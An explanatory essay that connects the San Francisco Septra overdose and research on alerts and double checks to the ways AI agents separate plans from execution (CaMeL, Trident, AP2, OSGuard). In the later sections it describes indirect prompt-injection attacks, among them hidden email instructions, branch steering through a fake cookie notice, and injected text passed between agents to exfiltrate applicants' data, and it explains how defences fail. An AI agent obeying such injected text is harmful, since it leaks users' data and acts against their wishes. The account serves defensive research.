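*Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015) describes how the error began. The doctor first entered the Septra as a dose per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg. When she reopened the order, the software kept the unit she had used last. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram.

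The software then multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. Each tablet contained 160 mg, so the order came to one tablet per kilogram, and 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg.

So the error arose from a correction a pharmacist had requested. A corrected order is a new order that can contain new mistakes, but people who have just discussed the right dose probably expect to see it on the screen. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit.

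The software warned the doctor about the dose, and she dismissed the alert. The hospital required a pharmacist to approve every order before it went to a nurse. The pharmacist who checked this one also got an alert and dismissed it. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says this pharmacist worked with three others in a room the size of a camper van, while alerts appeared for nearly every drug.

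The approved order went to a $7 million robot that picked the tablets, sealed them in bar-coded packets and sent them to the ward. Nobody in the pharmacy checked the packets. A hospital pharmacist quoted on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type said the hospital had dropped that check because the robot was so accurate. The robot also filled this order exactly as written.

The nurse was filling in on an unfamiliar ward and thought the dose was strange. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research study. She scanned a packet, and the software displayed an instruction to give 39 tablets. (Accounts differ on whether she scanned one packet or all of them, but more scans would have produced the same instruction.) The boy didn't object either. His mother had told him he would probably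 have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care.

### What did each check compare?

| Check | What it compared | Could it reveal the error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The dose with the software's limits | Yes | Doctor dismissed it |
| Alert to the pharmacist | The dose with the software's limits | Yes | Pharmacist dismissed it |
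| Pharmacist's review | The order with the intended treatment | Yes | Pharmacist approved the order |
| Robot | Nothing except the order | No | Packed 38½ tablets |
| Nurse's judgment | The dose with what patients usually take | Yes | Nurse had doubts but went ahead |
| Bar-code scan | The packets with the order | No | Confirmed the overdose |

The robot and the scanner could only carry out or confirm the order. In Wachter's phrase, the bar code's job at that stage is "to defend the order". If the nurse had tried to give the single tablet the boy needed, the software would have prompted the nurse to give the rest.

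The alerts, the pharmacist's review, and then the nurse could each have caught the error. But Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015) reports that the nurse thought the order was probably right, partly because she knew a doctor and a pharmacist had already accepted it. She didn't know that each of them had dismissed a warning, since the record she saw showed their approvals but not the warnings.

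Wachter argues, plausibly, that a technician counting the tablets by hand would have stopped partway through and asked the pharmacist about them. But handling an absurd quantity doesn't always make people stop. PSNet describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 mg of the seizure drug phenytoin as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and gave the whole amount, and the patient died. Comparing the dose with the order could have exposed that error, but not the one in San Francisco, where the order itself was wrong.

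*How does a 16-year-old boy receive 38 times the normal dose* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) summarizes the hospital's investigation, which attributed the overdose to overly complex ordering software, a busy pharmacy, too many alerts, a nurse on an unfamiliar ward, and a culture that may have discouraged questions. The investigation can show how these causes combined but not how often they do. Gross overdoses still happen. CLOSLER, a medical website, reports that a two-year-old died in 2024 after a hospital missed a decimal point in a dose of potassium phosphate.

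### Why do people dismiss alerts?

Wachter told WHYY in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians receive 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month. Most are false alarms, so people learn to click past them.

Override rates are high elsewhere as well. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where about 5.1 million prescribed medicines set off 4.4 million alerts. Users overrode 95% of the alerts and recorded no reason for 38%. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered, so a doctor who ordered ten drugs for a new patient would see about 32 alerts on average. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review that had already found override rates of 49% to 96%.

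A high override rate may be justified. If 95 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant, a careful doctor will dismiss 95. But a doctor who expects a warning to be irrelevant may not read it closely enough to recognize the other five. In a small sample of the Saudi alerts, reviewers most often judged overrides inappropriate when the alert concerned a drug allergy, which can be life-threatening. In another study, summarized by PSNet, overridden alerts on antibiotic orders were associated with dosing errors, and many of the overdoses reached patients.

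Hospitals can't easily fix this by adding or removing warnings. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a 2026 review, reports that software that warns more readily catches more problems but also raises more false alarms, and doctors become less responsive. Swiss physicians surveyed in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* complained of both too many alerts and missing ones. One had restarted a paused order for the opioid hydromorphone without noticing that a junior colleague had set the wrong dose, and no warning appeared.

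Better-targeted alerts may help. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. The new alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure may be a total or a rate per alert. If it is a rate, doctors changed fewer prescriptions overall, and some of the lost changes may have been useful.

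Another approach is to make an alert harder to dismiss. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that makes the prescriber retype an out-of-range dose instead of clicking "OK". The designers wanted to catch mistyped doses, and retyping should work well for that, since few people make the same typing slip twice. It might not have helped in San Francisco, because the doctor believed the dose was 160 and could have typed 160 again with the same wrong unit beside it. An alert showing "38½ tablets in one dose" would have given her a better chance of noticing the error, because it would have shown the dose in a form she hadn't already accepted.

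### Trusting the computer over one's own doubt

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the software gave no warning, or to follow the software when it is wrong. The nurse who accepted the scan made the second kind of error.

A case like this can't show how much the computer mattered, because a busy nurse might have given the tablets even without a scanner. Lyell, Magrabi, Raban and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested the effect directly by asking 120 senior medical students to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated ordering system. In some scenarios the software gave correct warnings, in some it gave wrong ones or failed to warn, and in others the students had no warning software.

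Correct software warnings greatly reduced the number of prescribing errors that students missed. But when the software failed to warn about an error, roughly a quarter to a third more of the students missed it than without the software. More than half also acted on false warnings. The students could have discovered the software's mistakes by looking up drug information themselves.

Students in a simulation may rely on software more than experienced doctors do, and they knew no real patient could be hurt. The experiment is still convincing because it compared their work with and without the software. The students could evidently find many of these errors on their own, and they looked less carefully when they thought the software was checking for errors.

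Trusting a reliable scanner is reasonable as long as the user knows what it tests. Suppose the nurse had thought there was a 30% chance that the order was wrong. If the packets contained what the order specified, the scan would show a match whether or not the order was correct. The match was no evidence about the order, so her estimate should have stayed at 30%. Instead, she seems to have taken the scan as an answer to her question about the dose.

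### Do two nurses catch more than one?

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check doses of dangerous drugs and doses for children before the first nurse gives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare results. If the first nurse says, "This is 5 mg, isn't it?", the second is more likely to agree.

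Independent checks are rare. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nearly 300 nurses give about 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for about 3,560 of these doses. Nurses did some form of double check for most of them, but only 36 checks, about 1%, were independent. In more than nine out of ten cases, the first nurse shared information that could have influenced the second.

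Where the hospital required double checks, doses that received one had about the same error rate as doses that did not. This is weaker evidence against double checking than it appears, because nurses did not complete the check for only a small share of those doses, and these may have differed in other ways. There were also only 36 independent checks, too few to measure their effect. Errors were less common when nurses chose to make a double check that wasn't required. Perhaps they paid more attention to a check they had chosen to make, but they may also have been more careful nurses, or less rushed.

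A randomized experiment gave a result more favorable to double checking. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking in simulated emergencies and planted two errors. About half of the single checkers and all of the double-checking pairs noticed a vial of the wrong drug. About a tenth of the single checkers and a third of the pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, but with so few pairs, this second difference could be due to chance.

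Double checking therefore seems able to help, perhaps most when the answer is visible on a label. Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. To find it, they had to recalculate the dose from the patient's weight, which a second person doesn't do when only confirming that the syringe matches the order. A second nurse in San Francisco who compared the tablets with the order would have counted 38½ and found that they matched.

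### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose the first check misses a fraction *a* of wrong orders and the second misses a fraction *b*. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, a fraction *ab* of wrong orders passes both. If each check misses 20% of wrong orders, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, pass both.

Usually, though, an order that fools one reviewer is more likely to fool the next. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same orders. The fraction that both miss is then:

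*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The square root comes from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, a check that misses a fraction *a* of errors has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)). The square root is the product of the two checks' standard deviations, and multiplying it by *r* gives the amount by which the fraction of errors that both checks miss exceeds *ab*. When *a* and *b* are both 0.2, the square root is 0.16.

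| Correlation (*r*) | Wrong orders that both checks miss | Chance that the second check misses an order the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many wrong orders get through as a designer would expect if they assumed the checks were independent. The second check still helps, since one check alone would miss 20%. At a correlation of 1, the second check catches no additional wrong orders, but it still uses resources and gives false reassurance.

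Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Imagine that three-quarters of wrong orders are obvious, like a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug, and every reviewer catches them. The other quarter look normal on the screen, and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all wrong orders, as before. But both miss 80% × 80% of the difficult quarter, which is 16% of all wrong orders and gives a correlation of 0.75. Putting the reviewers in separate rooms wouldn't lower the correlation, because the same orders would still look normal to both. To lower it, the reviewers would need different information.

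Adding a weak check can therefore help more than adding a strong one. Suppose the first check misses 20% of errors. If the second misses 50%, independently of the first, both miss 10% of errors. If the second misses only 20%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, both miss 12%.

The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but people may work less carefully when they know that someone else will check. Suppose that adding a second reviewer makes each of them miss 40% of wrong orders instead of 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss 28%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. The prescribing experiment gives some reason to worry about this. When the software failed to warn of an error, students who had it missed more errors than unaided students.

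No one can calculate the correlation between the checks' failures from the San Francisco case alone. Five independent checks that each missed 20% of wrong orders would still all miss about one in 3,000, and a large hospital handles so many orders that it should expect this to happen occasionally. The nurse's explanation that the earlier approvals reassured her is better evidence that the checks were not independent.

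### What makes a second check worth having?

A second check is most useful when it compares the order with information the first check didn't use. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl whose dose was doubled because emergency department staff recorded the wrong weight. The pharmacy would have received the same wrong weight, so a pharmacist could have recalculated the dose correctly and still approved it. The girl's mother, who knew her child and wasn't relying on the medical record, caught the error. Weighing the girl again would have been a better second check than repeatedly recalculating the dose.

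In the San Francisco case, the boy took one tablet at home, and evidence of that didn't depend on the order. A nurse could have learned it by looking up his home dose or by asking him or his mother how many tablets he usually took. Asking whether 39 tablets seemed right was less useful, because he had been told to expect a lot of pills.

Different software can also find different errors. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* cites a study of the machine-learning system that Sheba uses, conducted at two Boston medical centers. The existing alerts would not have produced 68% of the system's warnings. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of its warnings clinically valid, so most of the additional warnings were probably valid too.

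The person who finds a problem must also be able to stop the order. The nurse in San Francisco had the right suspicion but, Wachter says, didn't feel she had permission to halt the process. He recommends a rule borrowed from factories, that anyone who is unsure can stop the line without being punished. Following the rule takes extra time when the doubt is mistaken, but here it would have taken one conversation with a busy colleague.

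It is easy to have a second model check an AI agent's plan, but both models may miss the same errors, especially if the second sees only the plan. A program that pauses any email to more than 50 people would stop the sales figures from going to the company-wide mailing list without having to understand the manager's request. It would miss most other errors, but those misses would rarely depend on whether the second model had misread the plan.

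## How do AI agents separate a plan from its execution?

Many agents have no plan that anyone could check. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, the agent loop. After each tool call, a program adds the result to the conversation that began with the user's request, and the model rereads the whole conversation before choosing the next call. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

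Such an agent may write out its reasoning before each action, as in the ReAct pattern (short for "reason and act"), but it commits to only one action at a time. If a manager asks it to send the March sales figures to the finance team, the wrong address may first appear in the tool call that sends the email. This is like a doctor giving a drug without first writing an order. Working this way lets the agent adapt at once, for example by looking elsewhere if the file isn't in the usual folder. But Del Rosario and colleagues warn that ReAct agents sometimes get stuck repeating a failed action.

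The loop also lets anything the agent reads influence what it does next. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email or a web page. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, one of which contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address. The model receives the user's words and the attacker's words in the same conversation and may follow either. Most research on separating plans from execution aims to stop this attack, whereas hospital checks mainly guard against honest mistakes. A design can therefore do well in tests against prompt injection and still do little to catch a mistaken plan.

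### Writing the whole plan first

A plan-then-execute agent writes its list of steps before it reads any outside data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The agent plans to read today's calendar and then email John Doe, leaving the body of the message blank for now. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry can change what the email contains, but they can't add a step or a recipient.

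How well this separation works depends on the executor. A simple loop that runs each listed step does only what is on the list. But according to Del Rosario and colleagues, the executor can also be a complete ReAct agent that receives one step as its goal. This agent can improvise within a step, so whatever it reads while carrying out that step can influence it.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend limiting the damage by giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. While adding up costs, for example, it has a calculator but cannot send email. At the email step, however, it could still write to anyone unless the software also fixes the recipient.

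If the verifier that inspects the plan is a model, Del Rosario and colleagues suggest using a different model or prompt from the planner's, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. Some systems add a refiner, which corrects the problems the verifier finds. Without a verifier, the plan is like a medication order that goes straight from the doctor to the dispensing robot.

### Plans that a programmer approves

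Coding agents read and change a programmer's files, and some make the programmer the verifier. Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor both gained a plan mode in 2025. In this mode, the agent studies the code, may ask questions, and then writes a plan in ordinary language. The programmer can approve the plan or ask for changes, and the agent edits files only after approval.

The same model then usually does the work, with the approved plan as text in its context or in a file. Permission settings can require the programmer's consent for each edit or command, but they generally sort actions by type and don't check whether the plan included them. If a test fails for an unexpected reason, the agent can rewrite a part of the program that wasn't in the plan. Programmers often want this, since nobody can foresee every bug, but the plan they approved then no longer describes the work.

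### What holds an agent to its plan?

A plan of this kind is advisory. The model will often follow it, but no software stops an action that the plan leaves out. With an enforced plan, software outside the model either runs the listed steps itself or checks each action against the plan and blocks those that don't match. An advisory plan is like a medication order that a nurse has read but could still depart from, while an enforced plan is like a dispensing cabinet that stays locked without a matching order.

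An advisory plan can still prevent harm, because a reviewer may spot a bad step before the work begins. But the model can depart from the approved plan later. An enforced plan prevents all such departures, including useful ones, so if a capture error puts a wrong step in the plan, the software will carry it out exactly as written.

### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known design that enforces this separation is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one language model plans without ever seeing untrusted text, and a second reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL works and which flaw in the Dual LLM pattern it fixes.

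Suppose the manager's request is: "Ana emailed me the finance team's new address. Send the March sales figures there." The first model, called the privileged model, receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Simplified, the program might be:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Ana")
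address = ask_reader(message, "finance team's address", EmailAddress)
figures = find_file("March sales")
send_email(to=address, attachment=figures)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, now runs the program line by line. It fetches Ana's email and stores the text under the name `message`, where the privileged model can't read it. In the second line, the other model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns only an email address. If Ana has forwarded a message with a hidden instruction to send the payroll file, the instruction has no effect because no line of the program sends that file.

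The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned and send the sales figures to the attacker, which is the flaw Willison acknowledges in the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL deals with this by labeling every value with its source and who may read it. Because `address` came from an email, the interpreter labels it untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written in advance. An email policy might allow a message only if the recipient is on a list of known addresses. Otherwise, the system blocks the call or asks the manager.

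In CaMeL, a model writes the plan as a program, which serves as the record, and the interpreter executes that program. But the design doesn't require anyone to review the program as a whole. Policies check each call during execution, mostly by testing where the data came from. If the privileged model misunderstands the request and writes the company-wide mailing list into the program, the interpreter trusts that address because it came from the model and not from an email, and it sends the figures to the whole company unless a policy restricts the recipients.

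*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the plan before any tool runs, so a bad plan can't fail partway through and leave the work half done. The software maps every route the planner's program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. One rule requires the incident response team's approval before a security agent cuts a computer off from the network. If a route skips that approval, the software sends the planner a description of that route, and the planner repairs the program and resubmits it. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it can only enforce rules that someone has written down or a model has extracted from the request.

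### How much work can CaMeL still do?

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, with attacks planted in the data. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's early completion rate at 67%. Three teams that later reran the system got lower completion rates.

*Trident* (2026) tested the separation of plan from execution on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on something the agent has not yet read. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all of AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only its banking tasks.

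| Rerun of CaMeL | Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (*Trident*) | GPT-4.1 | 42% | None |
| AgentDojo (*Trident*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | None |
| AgentDojo (*SecureClaw*) | One configuration | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| AgentDojo banking (Garby and colleagues) | Two models | 38% with each | None in completed runs |
| ReplanInject (*Trident*) | GPT-4.1 | 7% | None |
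| ReplanInject (*Trident*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | None |

In *Trident*, the same two models completed 83% and 87% of the AgentDojo tasks without any defense, so CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks completed. With GPT-4.1, it also reduced the attack success rate from 34% to zero. But no AgentDojo attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 even without a defense, so CaMeL made that model complete far fewer tasks with no measured security gain. The ReplanInject attacks were harder to resist, and 13% succeeded against the undefended Sonnet 4.5.

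All three teams had built rival systems, and a competitor's setup may not show CaMeL at its best. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which one of CaMeL's developers co-wrote, reports a smaller drop in task completion. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 22 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. However, CaMeL ran without policies on this benchmark, and policies account for much of the drop elsewhere. In the banking test, turning them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

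### When the next step depends on the data

The ReplanInject results show that an early plan fails most badly when the right steps depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. *Trident* gives the example of a user whose manager has forwarded an email from a caterer. The user asks the agent to handle the requests in the email and pay from the team account. The email might contain one invoice, or an invoice and two questions, so nobody can list the right steps before reading it. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would be right for all the data the agent might find. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind, so an agent with a fixed plan can score fairly well there without dealing with the problem.

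*Trident* also breaks down CaMeL's failures by cause. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the ReplanInject task in only 116 of 1,215 runs, most of them under attack. In 377 runs, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. In another 574, nearly half of the total, a policy raised a false alarm, blocking a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. A more flexible plan would not have helped unless the policies had changed too.

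Fixed plans also fail in less obvious ways. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe agents that asked for data on one machine or period and received data on a similar one. The rest of the program had been written before the data arrived, so it ran with the wrong data. An agent that chose each step after seeing the previous result would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

A planner can get around the restriction by writing a program so general that it doesn't specify which actions to take. Garby and colleagues saw this when they ran CaMeL without policies and asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The interpreter enforced this program, but the file's contents determined the actions, and two attacks succeeded.

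CaMeL's protection also depends on which text the system treats as the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database, the second summarized them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The second agent put the summary inside its instructions to the third, so the third agent's planner read an attacker's hidden text as part of a trusted request. The planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing data and instructions through separate channels prevented this attack. In a benchmark with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and zero with the two channels.

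### Branches written in advance

A planner can prepare for several outcomes without seeing which one occurs. A doctor does the same by ordering a blood-pressure drug and telling nurses to withhold it if the patient's pressure is low. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Before the agent sees the screen, its planner writes a program that specifies conditions to check, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and an action for each result. A second model looks at the screen and checks the conditions, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

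These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of each plan went unused in a given run. With the strongest models, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of ordinary agents that look at the screen before every action.

Attackers can't add a branch to the plan, but they may be able to influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website without taking any action outside the plan. A plan with more branches can handle more situations, but it also gives an attacker more approved actions to choose from.

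### Making a new plan partway through

The alternative is to replan. In the ordinary plan-then-execute design, the planner reads what went wrong and revises the remaining steps. Del Rosario and colleagues consider this a better way to recover than having a ReAct agent choose its next step, because the planner can consider the whole task. But once the planner reads a web page or error message that an attacker could have written, the plan is no longer protected from the attacker's influence. The revised plan also needs its own check. In the San Francisco overdose, the doctor introduced the error while correcting an order that a pharmacist had just reviewed.

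When a program fails, CaMeL tries again without showing the planner the hidden data. Garby and colleagues point out that this can still leak information, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one fact about the data, such as whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. With enough retries, an attacker could work out the exact balance.

The system in *Trident* lets the planner receive a limited amount of information from untrusted data. One model plans, another reads the untrusted data, and a third writes the policies using only trusted information. The planner can query the reading model about whether the caterer's email contains an invoice, but it never receives the email's text. Each query has a fixed set of possible answers, and the software tracks the total information in the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three,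 because 2³ = 8.

The count gives a limit on how many courses of action an attacker can choose among. If answers may carry at most β bits and other feedback, such as news that a call failed, at most σ bits, the limit is 2^(β+σ). With three bits of answers and two of feedback, that is 32. In practice the limit is loose. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. *Trident* acknowledges that the limits never took effect in its main tests and credits the results to hiding the text, to the policies and to the user's approval.

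The policies are partly like orders that leave a detail to be filled in later. For example, a policy set before the agent reads the caterer's email might allow one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's own vendor records. The email can influence which vendor the agent pays but can't supply a new account number. The agent needs the user's approval for any action outside the task's policy, and the user can't approve one that breaks the company's overall rules.

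With four different models, this system completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, asking for approval about once per run. No attacks succeed if the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, and 3% to 5% succeed if the user approves everything. Real users fall somewhere in between. Under attack, the system completed only 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks where the right actions depend on the data.

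The user's approval matters even more in FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues. Its planner chooses one step at a time, but the software hides untrusted results from it and blocks risky calls. *Trident* tested FIDES on ReplanInject with Sonnet 4.5 and found that it completed 3% of tasks under attack. It completed 75% when a user could approve the blocked calls, but this left most of the difficulty of replanning to the user.

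### Signed instructions for payments

When an agent buys something, the shop and the payment company also need to know what the user authorized, and they can't inspect the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the authorization in signed digital documents called mandates. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. (Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes an earlier version, with an Intent Mandate for the user's initial request and a Cart Mandate for the final purchase.)

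If the user is present, they see the exact purchase and sign for it. Otherwise, they sign "open" mandates in advance that set limits, such as size 9 running shoes for under $120. The user does this on a screen that ordinary software controls, because a language model might misrepresent what they are signing. When the agent finds a pair, the shop signs a description of the purchase. The agent then prepares "closed" mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own digital key, which the open mandates name.

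The shop's software checks that the purchase meets every limit, and the payment company's software does the same for the payment. Neither check may rely on a language model. Because companies outside the agent enforce the plan, an agent misled by an injected instruction can't skip the checks. All parties keep receipts, so in a dispute they can compare what the user authorized with what the agent bought.

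An open mandate lets the agent act without knowing the shop or the final price, provided that someone can express what the user wants as limits that software can test. If nothing suitable costs less than $120, the agent has to go back to the user for a new mandate. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may present another open mandate only after a rejection, so it can't use the same permission to buy several pairs.

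One of AP2's aims is to let a shop tell whether an agent's request reflects what the user really wants. A signature can't fully establish that, because the agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it interprets the user's request. If the user asked for waterproof shoes, the agent left out "waterproof", and the user signed without noticing, every later check would pass.

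## Does checking an agent's plan reduce harmful actions?

CaMeL keeps injected instructions out of the plan, but it will still carry out a plan based on a misreading of the user's request. Catching that error requires a check, and since 2025 several teams have measured how well such checks work. Software that compares each action with fixed rules can stop every action that breaks them. A second language model stops some harmful actions but misses most of them. Checking the whole plan in advance had only a small effect in the one experiment that tested it separately, and people who review plans often trust bad ones or make good ones worse.

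### Completed tasks, safe verdicts and actual harm

Studies of agents report three outcomes that are easy to confuse: tasks the agent completed, plans or actions a checker judged safe, and harmful actions that took effect. Only the last shows whether a check prevented harm.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured all three with an agent that operates a desktop computer. They took ordinary tasks the agent could already do and changed the environment so that an easy shortcut would cause damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that should stay. After each run, software checked the computer's files and settings for damage.

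Without a checker, the agent reached its goal in all 45 tasks but caused damage in 17 of them, which a completion score would not have shown. The researchers then had a second model review each action before the agent took it. If the checker objected, the agent could propose up to two alternatives before the run ended.

With the checker, the agent caused damage in 15 tasks instead of 17. The checker turned one harmful run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

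The same checker looked much better when the researchers tested it on single actions. It correctly classified 79.9% of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. It was right about every action from ordinary tasks, but only about half of those from the tasks with hidden hazards. The situations that misled the agent seem to have misled the checker too, the kind of correlated failure that let the Septra overdose through.

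Harmful actions are the least studied of the three outcomes. Like OSGuard, *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) and *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compare the number of unsafe or forbidden actions with and without an automatic check. Only *Soteria* separately tests checking the whole plan. All three used test environments, so they provide no direct evidence about losses or injuries in real use.

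### What happened when people could edit the plan?

The most detailed study of human plan review is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which analyzed results from 248 people who worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent drafted a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could change neither the plan nor the actions, one could edit only the plan, one could change only the actions, and one could change both. Plan editors could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. People who could change the actions could approve each one, comment on it or replace it. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request with all necessary details.

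| Task | Plan quality, original | Plan quality, edited | Correct result: neither open | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
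| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Letting people edit the plan did not help on average. The differences in average accuracy could be due to chance, but the overall drop in plan quality was statistically significant. The researchers left out four participants who had each produced more than three poor plans, so the true effect of editing may have been slightly worse than reported.

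Editing improved only the plan for the currency exchanges. The agent had put both exchanges into one step. Because it could take only one action per step, it always left one out. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people noticed the problem. Editing made all three perfect plans worse. In the alarm task, where the plan was already perfect, the success rate was 95% when people could change nothing and 75% when they could edit only the plan.

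People also trusted most of the flawed plans. All three high-risk tasks (the currency exchanges, the credit card payment and the repair) began with an imperfect plan. Among participants who could not edit these plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, depending on the task and group.

That figure overstates how badly people judged. The researchers counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan scored below 5, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time with the imperfect credit card plan when nobody intervened. The clearest failure is the currency task, where at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, even though the plan never worked.

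For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was perfect, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could change the actions got the right result in nearly a quarter of cases, compared with about one in twenty for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, about a third of the perfect plans still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action, errors that checking the plan could not have caught.

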